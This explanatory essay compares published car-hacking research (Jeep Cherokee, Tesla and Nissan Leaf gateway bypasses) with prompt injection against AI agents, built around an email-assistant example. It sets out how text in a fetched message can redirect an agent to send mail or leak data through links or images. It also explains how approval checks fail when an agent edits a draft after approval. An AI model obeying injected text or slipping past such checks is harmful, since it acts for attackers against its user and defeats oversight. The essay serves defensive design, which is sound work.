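# Separating untrusted input from privileged actions in AI agents: lessons from vehicle networks

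## Vehicle networks, AI agents and the problem they share

Some computer systems take in data from strangers and also control things that no stranger should control. In a car with an internet connection, for example, the radio receives data from outside, and the brakes respond to messages from other computers in the car. An AI agent is another such system. It is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are software functions that can, for example, read a file or send a message.

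Untrusted input is any data that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. A privileged action is one whose consequences an attacker would want, such as braking a car or sending an email from another person's account. Engineers who build vehicle networks or AI agents have to let untrusted input in without letting it cause privileged actions. Carmakers faced this problem about a decade before agent developers did.

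An email assistant is a minimal example of the problem in AI agents. A user asks it to summarise a message from a supplier. The assistant can fetch the message, and it can also send email because users like to have their replies written for them.

### Control units on one wire

A modern car contains dozens of control units, the small computers that run the engine, brakes, airbags, locks and much else. They exchange messages over a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, a shared wire on which every unit receives every message. The German supplier Bosch began work on the standard in 1983. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) gives examples of what the units exchange. A transmission controller can request less torque from the engine during a gear change, which spares the clutch. If the airbags go off, their controller can have the engine controller shut down the fuel pump.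 A separate cable for every such pair would be heavy and expensive, and the shared wire replaced many such cables.

A CAN message consists of a number, followed by at most eight bytes of data and a checksum. The number usually gives the type of message and also sets its priority. If two units start transmitting at the same moment, the one with the less urgent message detects the clash and stops, and the more urgent message goes through undamaged. The checksum lets receivers discard messages that electrical noise has garbled. This is a good design for a network that has to carry engine and brake data in real time.

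The basic format includes no proof of the sender. The checksum doesn't help, because any unit can compute a correct one for any message. Foster and Koscher write that each unit can send arbitrary messages and the others cannot verify where they came from. A steering controller that acts on messages from the parking assistant would act the same way on an identical message from the radio. Adding a cryptographic proof later is awkward because the eight-byte payload leaves little room for one beside the data. The designers had guarded against noise and faulty parts, but not against hostile units, which were a fairly remote threat when getting onto the wire meant getting into the car.

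### Head units, interface chips and gateways

Most cars now have several CAN buses because traffic outgrew a single wire and different functions need different speeds. A fast bus can serve the engine and brakes while a slower one serves lights and doors. Carmakers generally have not cut the entertainment system off from the brakes completely, because ordinary features depend on links between systems. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of central locking, which needs a link to crash detection so that the doors unlock after the airbags deploy. In a car that Foster and Koscher describe, the radio received the vehicle's speed from the anti-lock braking controller and adjusted its volume to match. The same radio produced the clicking of the turn signal, which relays used to make.

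Each of these features needs a permitted path, which is a route through a boundary that designers leave open on purpose. Demand for such features, or feature pressure, makes a car with completely separate networks hard to sell.

The radio is now part of the head unit, the infotainment computer behind the dashboard screen. The head unit also handles navigation and wireless connections, so it receives a great deal of untrusted input. In some designs, its main processor reaches the CAN bus only through an interface chip, a small processor in the same housing that sends and receives CAN messages for it. In principle, this creates a boundary inside the head unit, because an attacker who controls the main processor still has to get messages through the interface chip.

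A gateway joins two or more vehicle networks and passes selected messages between them. It can enforce a security rule, such as sending the car's speed to the radio but blocking all messages from the radio to the brakes. But engineers also install gateways simply to route traffic, and a routing table written to support features doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. This distinction became hard to ignore in the summer of 2015, when the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely.

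### How an agent picks its next step

A language model only produces a likely next token for a given sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An agent runs this computation in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps, two of them optional. The email assistant goes through the four essential steps as follows.

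1. The developer's standing instructions enter the sequence, followed by the user's request for a summary.
2. The model generates a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Here it is a call to fetch the supplier's latest message.
3. Ordinary software outside the model executes the call.
4. The result, meaning the full text of the supplier's message, joins the same sequence, and the model runs again over the whole of it.

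The model's next output should be a summary, but it could also be another tool call, including one that sends email. The model produces either one by the same computation over the same tokens, some of which now come from the supplier. Wang and colleagues contrast agents, which keep trusted instructions and untrusted results in a single memory, with conventional programs, which can have isolated interfaces for different inputs.

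Developers' software inserts role tags into the sequence to label one stretch as the developer's instructions, another as the user's words and another as the output of a tool. Users normally cannot type a genuine tag, because the provider's software neutralises the attempt. Training is supposed to make the model follow text under the user's tag and treat text under the tool tag only as information. This training only partly succeeds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a text largely from its style, which tends to override the tag when the two conflict.

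The basic CAN bus has no trustworthy label showing where a message came from. An agent is slightly better off because it has such a label for its input, but the component that should follow the label does so unreliably.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an AI model's input that makes it follow the text's author instead of its user. In the direct form, a person types text into the model's input that overrides the instructions of the application's developer. In the indirect form, someone without access to the application plants the text in something the model will later fetch. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, and its scenarios included personal assistants that read and send email. The indirect form is the one that matters for an email assistant, because users are very unlikely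 to attack their own mailboxes, but anyone can send email to them.

Several people noticed the flaw in 2022. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May as "command injection". In September, after Riley Goodside had published examples in which text submitted for translation redirected the model, the programmer Willison (2022) proposed the name now in use, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the term four months before he did.

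Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the problem resembles SQL injection. Programs query databases in SQL, and a careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL. If the input contains SQL, the database may execute it. The long-established fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's values separately and the database never interprets the values as commands. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he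 thought the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture language models then used.

The likeness between prompt injection and SQL injection can therefore mislead. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A database engine treats commands and values as different things, so a fix can enforce a difference that already exists. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so filters, special training and markings around the data all try to add a distinction that the model does not have. He worries that a developer who has dealt with SQL injection will look for the equivalent of the parameterised query, find a product that resembles it, and consider the problem solved.

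Models have become harder to fool. In a note to their plain-language account of their work, from June 2026, Ye and colleagues cite tests in which skilled people got past the leading models of late 2025 nearly every time. They also cite a later set of automated attacks, which succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 11% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 25%. Both models already had successors by then. Even so, a failure rate of a few per cent would be enough for an attacker, who can send the email assistant as many messages as he likes.

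### Data and commands in one channel

The security writer Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, says this problem belongs to an older family of faults. In the 1960s the American telephone network carried its control signals along the same path as the voices, so callers could get free calls by playing a tone of 2,600 hertz into the handset. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the fault would remain. Signaling System 7, a redesign that became a standard in the 1980s, removed it by moving the commands to a channel that callers could not reach. Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), draws the same parallel and uses the engineers' term for the old arrangement, in-band signalling.

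Schneier argues that a language model cannot be redesigned in the same way, because people want data to influence its behaviour. For example, a user may ask the email assistant to read the supplier's message and accept if the new delivery date falls before the end of the month. The supplier's text should then affect whether the assistant sends an email. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and they report that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads, then fail when a task depends on it. A defence that makes the assistant ignore the message gains security by removing a useful function, as removing the radio from a car would.

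It is an open question whether the two paths will always be inseparable. David C thinks there may never be a full fix. Schneier expects that researchers will eventually find a way to separate them, and advises care until then. On either view, anyone building an agent now has to work without a full fix.

### Whose authority the program uses

Apart from why the model followed the wrong text, we can ask why the email assistant was able to do damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of this problem, describes an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission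 to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to do, and the billing information was lost.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the fact that the compiler in his example had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and so could only choose a file they were already authorised to write to.

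The email assistant is a deputy of this kind, because text from a supplier with no authority to send the user's mail can make the assistant send it. David C prefers this description to the comparison with SQL. However, while programmers could fix the compiler, he considers language models "inherently confusable" and so recommends limiting what a confused model can do. He advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to judge the design by the worst that attacker could do.

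Limiting the deputy means applying least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Basic CAN does not enforce this rule. The radio needs to receive the speed and does not need to address the brakes, yet it can send any message that another unit can. The problem is subtler with the email assistant. It needs only to read during the summary, but a fixed grant of both reading and sending looks justified because it needs both over a working day.

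David C relays a finer-grained rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read the supplier's message could not either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from replying to the supplier when the user asks it to.

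### The lethal trifecta

Willison later offered users a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. The email assistant has all three, because its mailbox is private, strangers can write to that mailbox, and its send tool can carry data out. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions, or no way to receive the result.

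An assistant without a send tool can still communicate outward if it can load an image from a web address or show the user a link, because the image request or the click can carry data to the attacker's server. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found the combination, and he notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave, rather than relying on making the model immune. He is critical of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

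The test is limited because it covers only theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files can do harm without any way to send data out, and an attacker can brake a car without the driver's private data. A question that applies to both cars and agents has to cover privileged actions in general: if an attacker takes over the part that reads untrusted input, what still stops the privileged action?

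The question assumes that the attacker has already taken over the part that reads untrusted input. In a car, that part is usually the head unit, and an interface chip or a gateway might stop the action, provided the attacker cannot rewrite its rules from the head unit. In the email assistant described so far, nothing stops the action, because one model reads the message and issues the tool calls, and the send tool accepts any recipient. Better training is worthwhile because it makes takeovers rarer, but it cannot stop the action once a takeover has succeeded. A send tool that accepts only addresses the user has typed would offer some protection, as would a person who confirms each message, or a design in which a second model without tools does the reading. All of these still let some replies out, because the user wants them sent, and an attacker who controls the reading can still try to influence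 those replies.

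## From the first car experiments to the Jeep Cherokee, 2010–2015

By 2010 several research groups had written that the CAN bus does not verify who sent a message, and some had fooled single components on a laboratory bench. That year a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested attacks on a complete car. Their paper, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, reports that with a laptop connected to the car's internal network they could falsify the speedometer reading, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did.

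### One car, two buses

The car had two CAN buses, a fast one for the engine and brake controllers and a slower one for the door locks and the radio. The radio had no direct connection to the brakes, but the telematics unit, a built-in mobile phone that calls for help after a crash, was connected to both buses. The researchers loaded their own code into the telematics unit from the slow bus, and the unit then relayed their messages onto the fast bus. A radio bought from a third party could in principle do the same.

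Central locking was one reason for connecting the buses, because the lock motors are on the slow bus and crash detection is on the fast one. The telematics unit also has to receive crash data before it can report a crash.

The researchers had assumed that the carmaker split the network for security. A year later, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011), by much the same team, corrected this. People in the industry had told the team that bandwidth and ease of integration had often driven the split. The car's network standard did reflect some concern for security. It treated the fast bus as more trusted and required gateways to accept new firmware only from that side. The telematics unit was not formally a gateway, and it took its firmware from the slow bus.

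Critics of the 2010 paper objected that the researchers had plugged a laptop into the car, and that anyone with that much access could cut a brake line instead. Checkoway and colleagues accepted the objection and set out to break into a car's systems without touching the car.

### Reaching the car from outside

The researchers tested a moderately priced saloon with fewer than 30 control units, a model the manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of in the year. They found working attacks through objects that other people bring to the car, through short-range radio and through the mobile phone network. One attack went through the diagnostic device that mechanics plug in during a service. Another used a phone that the owner had paired with the car over Bluetooth, and a third needed only a phone call to the telematics unit. They also altered a music file so that it played normally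 on a PC but made the car's CD player send CAN messages of their choosing.

A CD player could send CAN messages because media players were connected to the bus to sound chimes, show messages on the console and support hands-free calls, or so that a workshop could update every control unit in the same way. Once the researchers controlled any unit on any bus, they could use the bridging technique from 2010 to reach the rest. Checkoway and colleagues write that every flaw they demonstrated led to complete control of the vehicle's systems. In one test they took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime.

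### Features, suppliers and firmware

The researchers recommended reducing what outsiders could reach and making the code behind it more robust, as a stopgap until someone redesigned the architecture. They advised against relying on physically separate networks, because the functions that buyers expect depend on many links between control units. For the same reason, they did not see removing or hardening single components, such as the telematics unit, as the solution.

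The researchers also noticed that virtually all of the flaws lay at the boundary between code from different organisations. The telematics unit, for example, used modem software from Airbiquity that supported packets of up to 1,024 bytes. The code connecting this modem to the rest of the unit was written for packets not much longer than 100 bytes, presumably because well-formed commands never were. The researchers found no flaw in the modem itself. The mistake was in a lower layer than the check on the caller's identity, so the check did not cover it. A short time limit on unidentified callers still obstructed the attack until the researchers found errors in the identity check too.

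Checkoway and colleagues blame the way the industry buys software. A carmaker writes a specification and contracts for a finished part, as it would for a mechanical component. The supplier tests the part against the specification. The carmaker then has to fit the parts together, often without access to their source code, and is unlikely to spot an unwritten assumption. The researchers found a leftover function in the CD player for updating its firmware from a disc, and the carmaker appears not to have known about it.

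The researchers also recommended that control units connected to several buses accept new firmware only from the bus with the smallest external attack surface, the one outsiders have the fewest ways to reach. A unit's firmware contains any rules it applies to the messages it passes on, so anyone who can replace the firmware can remove those rules. The researchers expected this measure to make attacks harder but not to stop all of them. For instance, it would not have protected the telematics unit from the phone-call attack, which targeted that unit directly.

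They also recommended that an incoming call over the mobile connection only wake the car, which should then dial out to collect any requests. They made both recommendations four years before the Jeep Cherokee hack became well known.

### The Jeep's head unit and its interface chip

The argument about physical access continued. With a grant from DARPA, the American defence research agency, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had controlled a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a wired connection. Toyota replied that it and the rest of the industry were focused on wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, and that it believed its systems were robust. Miller and Valasek later tested that kind of assurance on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which they picked because it looked like one of the easier targets (Valasek and Miller, 2015, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*).

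The Jeep's head unit, which the supplier Harman built and Fiat Chrysler sold under the name Uconnect, handled the radio, navigation, apps, Bluetooth, a Wi-Fi hotspot and a mobile data connection. It was also connected to both of the car's CAN buses, one for the brakes, steering, engine and transmission, and the other for the doors, seats and air conditioning. The researchers' list of units on the second bus includes the remark "Not a Bridge" in the entry for the radio. Presumably this means that the radio was not supposed to pass messages between the buses, although the wiring did not prevent it from doing so.

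A boundary still separated the main processor, which ran the apps and the wireless connections, from the interface chip, the only one of the two that could send CAN messages. The chip used little power, so it could stay on all the time, monitor CAN traffic and wake the main processor when necessary. The designers may therefore have separated the two as much to save the battery as for security.

The boundary was fairly strict. The main processor could ask the interface chip to send messages from a prepared set, most of them with fixed contents, and Valasek and Miller found no command for sending an arbitrary message. With control of the main processor alone, they could change the radio volume, the fan speed and the picture on the screen, and read the car's position, but they could not operate the brakes. They reported the way into the main processor to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014 and a way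 past the chip in March 2015, so the chip seems to have delayed them.

Valasek and Miller got around this restriction by replacing the interface chip's firmware. Owners and workshops could update the head unit from a USB stick, and during an update the main processor passed new firmware to the chip. An attacker who controlled the main processor could send the chip altered firmware in the same way. Valasek and Miller's version forwarded any message they liked, so they were no longer limited to the prepared set.

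This was close to the arrangement that the 2011 paper had warned against. The interface chip was on both buses, and it accepted new firmware from the most exposed computer in the car. The paper's advice was about buses, however, and the Jeep's chip received its firmware over an internal link within the head unit, so a designer could have followed the advice literally and still arrived at the Jeep's design. The underlying principle is that a component that enforces a restriction should not take its program from the component it restricts. The email assistant would have the same fault if its send tool accepted only addresses from an approved list that the assistant could edit.

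An obvious remedy is for the chip to check a cryptographic signature showing that new firmware came from the manufacturer. This would have closed the route that Valasek and Miller used, but it might not have been enough. When they considered how they would have got past a signature check, they looked briefly at the chip's code for handling messages from the main processor and saw several probable memory errors, which they did not test because they did not need them. They thought the code was weak because its programmers had trusted the main processor not to send hostile messages.

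### An internal service on the mobile network

An attacker had to control the main processor before any of this mattered. The way in was a service that programs on the head unit used to call each other's functions. Such a service normally has only trusted callers, but this one accepted anonymous connections. One of the functions was designed to run any command the caller supplied. That was reasonable enough among programs from the same manufacturer, but it let strangers who connected take control of the processor.

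The researchers first reached the service through the Jeep's Wi-Fi hotspot, an optional extra that cost about $35 a month and had a range of roughly 32 metres. Then they noticed that the service was also listening on the car's Sprint mobile data connection. They had assumed that Sprint would block connections between its customers' devices, but it did not, and Valasek in Pittsburgh could contact the Jeep in St Louis.

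Fiat Chrysler gave its own account to the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a chronology from 23 July, its American company, FCA US (2015), said that a communications port had unintentionally been left open and that the radio's firewall rules were wide open by default. It also said that an outside firm had found a potential vulnerability during a penetration test in January 2014, nine months before the researchers' first report. In a second chronology, from August, FCA US conceded that it had not identified some of the radio's security issues when it launched its connected services.

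The 2011 observation about organisational boundaries fits this case fairly well. Harman supplied the head unit, Fiat Chrysler connected it to the brakes, and Sprint ran the mobile network through which outsiders could reach it. The Jeep had an internal service that required no password, and the network did not block outsiders from connecting to it. Either protection would have limited the harm.

### Steering commands and conflicting messages

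With the altered firmware installed, the researchers could send any message on either bus. The control units that received the message determined whether the car acted on it.

Steering had only recently become reachable in this way. In 2011 Checkoway and colleagues still counted it among the last functions without computer control, except in cars that could park themselves. The Jeep could, and its parking assistant turns the steering wheel by sending the power steering control unit messages over the bus that specify how hard to turn and in which direction. The control unit has to accept these messages for the feature to work, and on basic CAN that means accepting them from any sender. Lane keeping and automatic braking created similar permitted paths. Valasek and Miller believed that such systems made driving safer, but that each new one also gave attackers more to exploit.

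When an attacker sends false messages, the genuine control unit keeps transmitting, so the receiver gets two sets of messages that contradict each other. The brake unit in the Toyota Prius acted on whichever message it received more often, so an attacker could override the genuine messages by sending a great many false ones. The Jeep's brake unit instead switched off collision prevention altogether when some messages called for emergency braking and others, from the real collision prevention system, did not. The Jeep's parking assistant also went offline when messages conflicted, although the steering wheel might move slightly first, especially in a stationary car.

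This is a plausibility check, in which the receiving unit tests whether a message makes sense alongside the other information it has. The check was in the brake unit, whose firmware the researchers had not altered, so it still worked after they had taken over the main processor and the interface chip. Of all the obstacles in the Jeep, it comes closest to showing what still stops the privileged action after such a takeover.

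With this check, an attacker who cannot make the car brake can still disable collision prevention, but that is much less harmful because the driver can still use the brake pedal. The check also works only while the genuine unit keeps transmitting. Valasek and Miller got around it for steering by first silencing the parking assistant's control unit, so that nothing contradicted their messages.

To do this they needed diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests and repairs. As a second check, most control units ignore these messages when the car is travelling faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, because mechanics don't work on moving cars. At lower speeds the messages still worked, and one function, intended for bleeding the brakes during maintenance, left the slowly moving Jeep without brakes. The researchers noted that an attacker who forged the speed reading might also get around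 the speed limit on diagnostic messages.

It is hard to say how much protection these checks gave, because the researchers were mainly interested in the remote route and put minimal effort into defeating the checks. *Wired*, the magazine that broke the story, reported more than their paper describes. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes software vulnerabilities, summarized the article in its notice *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). According to the summary, at lower speeds the researchers could kill the engine and engage or disable the brakes, and they could steer only when the Jeep was in reverse. They could also disable the transmission, for which the summary gives no speed restriction, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. The CERT Coordination Center concludes that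 the safety systems in these vehicles reduce such attacks but do not completely prevent them.

### Disclosure, patch and recall

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about each of their three findings as they made it. They had already reported a weakness that an attacker could use over Wi-Fi from close to the car when, in May 2015, they reported the last finding, that the same weakness could be reached over a nationwide mobile network.

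| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The researchers report that the internal service is exposed and vulnerable. |
| March 2015 | They report that the main processor can reprogram the interface chip, and that they will present their work in August. |
| May 2015 | They report that the service is reachable over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. |
| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases a patch. |
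| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes its article. |
| 23–24 July 2015 | Sprint's network starts blocking the connections, and Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles. |

The last row covers two days because the accounts differ. Valasek and Miller date both events to 24 July, but FCA US's *Statement* (2015) says the block was fully in place on 23 July. The company filed its recall report with the regulator the same day, according to NHTSA. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015), the company describes the defect as flaws in the radio software that could give third parties unauthorised access to some networked control systems.

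The number of affected vehicles surprised the researchers. They had scanned the network and used how often the same car turned up twice to estimate that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. They later said this estimate seemed "a bit low". When the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the recall, its form listed no crashes or injuries, and the only incident under "other" was the researchers' public demonstration.

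The block on Sprint's network took effect at once and required nothing from owners or dealers, but the new software had to be installed on each car separately. Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners so that they could install it themselves. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), about three quarters of the vehicles had received the remedy by the April 2016 report, and 1,397,612 out of 1,416,832, or nearly 99%, by the July 2017 report. Until a car had the new software, it depended on the carrier's block. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from the US government's team for industrial control systems, pointed out that the car's existing software was still vulnerable, and someone close enough to use the car's Wi-Fi could still get in.

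Valasek and Miller scanned a car before and after the patch and found that the number of reachable network services fell from eight to zero. As far as they could tell, the car no longer accepted any incoming internet connections. This brought it roughly into line with the 2011 advice that a car should fetch its own data rather than accept it from callers.

It is less clear whether the patch changed the path from the head unit's main processor to the brakes. Valasek and Miller did not study the patch extensively, and they do not say whether the main processor could still rewrite the interface chip's firmware. The CERT Coordination Center writes that the update closed the listening services "among other things", without listing the others. ICS-CERT reports that the researchers confirmed the patch worked against the vulnerability, by which it means the unauthorised connection from outside. None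 of these accounts mentions a signature check on the chip's firmware, and a software update could not disconnect the head unit from either bus. If the internal path stayed the same, an attacker could have used a new flaw in the Bluetooth or Wi-Fi software to reach the brakes by the same route.

The CERT Coordination Center called such updates necessary but insufficient. It advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote connections, or at least to limit access to them carefully. Chrysler put a secure gateway into later models, but the recalled cars kept their original network.

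## Dedicated gateways in the Tesla Model S and the Nissan Leaf

The Jeep had no gateway between its head unit and its brakes, so its case doesn't show how much a dedicated one would have helped. The Tesla Model S and the second-generation Nissan Leaf each had a dedicated gateway, and researchers got messages past both.

In the Model S, the gateway is a small separate computer in the same housing as the head unit. It exchanges data with the head unit over an internal Ethernet network and has its own connections to the CAN buses. According to Andy Greenberg's report in *Wired* (2016), it let only certain commands pass from the infotainment system to the driving components.

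### The Tesla gateway's firmware check

Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, announced in *Car Hacking Research* (2016) that it had taken remote control of an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. The attack started in the car's web browser. Two flaws there and a third in the operating system gave the researchers full control of the head unit. The gateway still kept them from sending commands to the steering or brakes, Greenberg writes, so they replaced its firmware.

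The gateway received its updates from the head unit. Nie, Liu and Du explain in *Free-Fall* that it checked new update software with a checksum. Like the checksum in a CAN message, this could detect accidental damage but could not show who had written the file, because anyone who altered the file could compute a matching checksum. The Jeep's interface chip had a similar weakness because it also took its program from the processor it was supposed to restrict.

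The designers had also given the gateway diagnostic functions for maintenance, which the head unit could call. One of them passed any message to any CAN bus, bypassing the list of permitted commands. It was hard to use once the car was switched on, but the researchers' modified firmware removed that obstacle.

Control of the gateway also weakened checks elsewhere in the car. The gateway forwards some messages between buses, including the car's speed, and control units use them to check commands. The boot, for example, would not open at high speed even if the researchers sent the command directly. When Nie and colleagues changed the gateway's forwarding table to stop the relevant messages, the boot could open. The Jeep's brake unit could still detect contradictory messages after the head unit was compromised, because it received both versions, but the Tesla's boot relied on the gateway to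 forward the messages used in its check.

Diagnostic messages could also silence the stability control unit at low speed. The speedometer then stopped updating, and the car lost power assistance for steering and brakes, making both harder to use. Greenberg reports that the team also applied the brakes of a moving car remotely. CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, a US government advisory, judged that a working attack would be difficult to build because it required a browser compromise, another flaw to gain full privileges, and custom firmware. The browser also had to be running, and Tesla and Tencent disagreed about whether the driver had to do anything else.

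### Code signing in 2016 and the bypass in 2017

Tesla patched the flaws in the browser and the operating system. JB Straubel, its chief technical officer, told Greenberg that the browser flaw was "not the real issue". He was more worried that anyone who got deep enough into the car could rewrite the firmware of the driving components. Within ten days of Keen's report, Tesla sent its cars an update that introduced code signing. Straubel said the company had been working on this for months and had brought it forward.

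With code signing, a device accepts new firmware only if it carries a valid digital signature. Anyone can verify the signature, but producing one requires a secret key that only Tesla holds. Charlie Miller told Greenberg that the Jeep attack might still have been possible with code signing, but so much harder that he and Valasek probably wouldn't have tried.

Many of the car's control units are too small to check signatures, so Tesla had the gateway do it. According to Nie and colleagues, the gateway checked the signature on an update program and then ran it, and the update program checked the firmware for each control unit before installing it. This avoided replacing the control units, but an attacker who got the gateway to run an unsigned update program could skip all the later checks.

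Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported that the lab had bypassed code signing within a year and could again control many units at once, which it demonstrated by making a Model X perform a light show. The lab's 2018 slides, *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*, explained the bypass. The gateway checked an update program's signature when the head unit handed it over, and only then gave the file the reserved name under which it would run after a restart. But the bootloader, the small program that starts all the others, still checked only the checksum, so an unsigned file would run if it got the reserved name another way. The gateway blocked the obvious ways, but the researchers got around the block because two parts of the gateway's software interpreted file names differently.

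According to the slides, a failed bootloader update can leave the car unusable. The researchers also thought a new bootloader would achieve little without a chip that verified its own software at startup, since the rest of the gateway's code might have flaws too.

Tesla fixed the bypass within days. It also tightened the firewall rules, repaired many bugs in the update programs and prevented cars from returning to older software. Without that last measure, an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw, because old firmware still carries a genuine signature. The slides do not list a new bootloader among the fixes. By July 2017, when Keen published its statement, most active cars had the patches. Tesla sends updates wirelessly, so patching went much faster than the Jeep's recall.

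### The Model 3 gateway in 2023

The bootloader in the Model 3's gateway did check signatures. In *Unlocking the Drive*, Berard and Dehors of the security firm Synacktiv describe how they got past this check for the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2023. The gateway's software seemed to them thoroughly audited and safely developed. Tesla had also strengthened the head unit. They first took over a Bluetooth program, but it was so tightly restricted that they had to go through the wireless chip to reach the rest of the system.

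The gateway was vulnerable because it checked update files in one phase and installed them in a later one without checking them again. In the first phase, it fetched each file from the head unit and checked its signature. If a file failed, the gateway left it on its memory card, where it could replace an earlier file that had passed. The gateway would then install the unsigned file in the second phase.

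The researchers could remove the signature check because updates could also replace the bootloader, which the chip had no hardware to verify. Their firmware then had unrestricted access to the vehicle and chassis buses.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity, although an attacker must already have privileged control of the infotainment system to exploit it. Tesla fixed it in firmware 2023.12. The gateway now deletes files that fail the signature check and gives those that pass a specific name, and Tesla also signs the list of files in an update. The researchers had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack. Tesla had given them two head units and login access for research, and the contest froze the software version a month in advance.

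All of these attacks left the signature scheme intact. In 2017 and 2023 the researchers found a point where the gateway ran or installed a file without requiring a valid signature on that exact file. A permission check on an AI agent can fail in the same way. If a person must approve each message that the email assistant sends, but the assistant can still edit the draft after the approval, it can send a message the person never approved.

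### The Leaf's interface chip

A team at PCAutomotive, a security company in Budapest, attacked a Leaf made in 2020. They built a test bench partly from scrapyard components, got into the head unit over Bluetooth, and kept their access through the car's mobile connection. Evdokimov and Motspan presented the work as *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2025.

As in the Jeep, a separate interface chip in the head unit sent CAN messages for the main processor. But this chip accepted only signed firmware, and it checked the signature both at the end of an update and at every startup. The Tesla gateway's bootloader lacked the startup check in 2017. The chip also had an allowlist of message numbers, so the main processor could choose the contents of a message but could send it only under a number on the list.

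After seeing how signature checks protected the update process, the researchers turned to the code that handled requests from the main processor. There was a lot of this code, because the chip accepted many kinds of request and had a separate routine for each. One routine copied incoming data into a space too small for it. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let the researchers run their own code on the chip.

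The researchers' new code could send messages without checking the allowlist. The signature checks did not stop it because they covered firmware when the chip installed it or started up, whereas this code arrived as data while the chip was running. NVD's *CVE-2025-32058 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker who controls the main processor can use the flaw to send arbitrary messages on the connected bus. Valasek and Miller had suspected errors of this kind in the Jeep's chip but had not tested them.

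A signature proves who wrote a program, but a signed program can still contain mistakes. The flawed routine was part of Bosch's genuine firmware, so stricter signing would have protected the flaw too. Supporting fewer request types with simpler formats would have been more useful, because it would have left less code on the chip for an attacker to probe. The same applies to software that checks an agent's tool calls, since it has to interpret text that a compromised model may have written.

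### Diagnostic messages and the Leaf's gateway

Once the researchers controlled the interface chip, they could send any message on the infotainment system's own bus. A separate gateway separated that bus from the rest of the car, but its rules let their messages through. The researchers did not replace the gateway's firmware, and they report no memory error in it.

The gateway filtered messages from the infotainment side by number, using a separate list of accepted numbers for each of the other networks. Most entries were single numbers or short runs, but four of the five lists, including those for the chassis and driver-assistance networks, also included the whole range used for diagnostic messages. Only the network for diagnostic equipment accepted nothing from the infotainment side.

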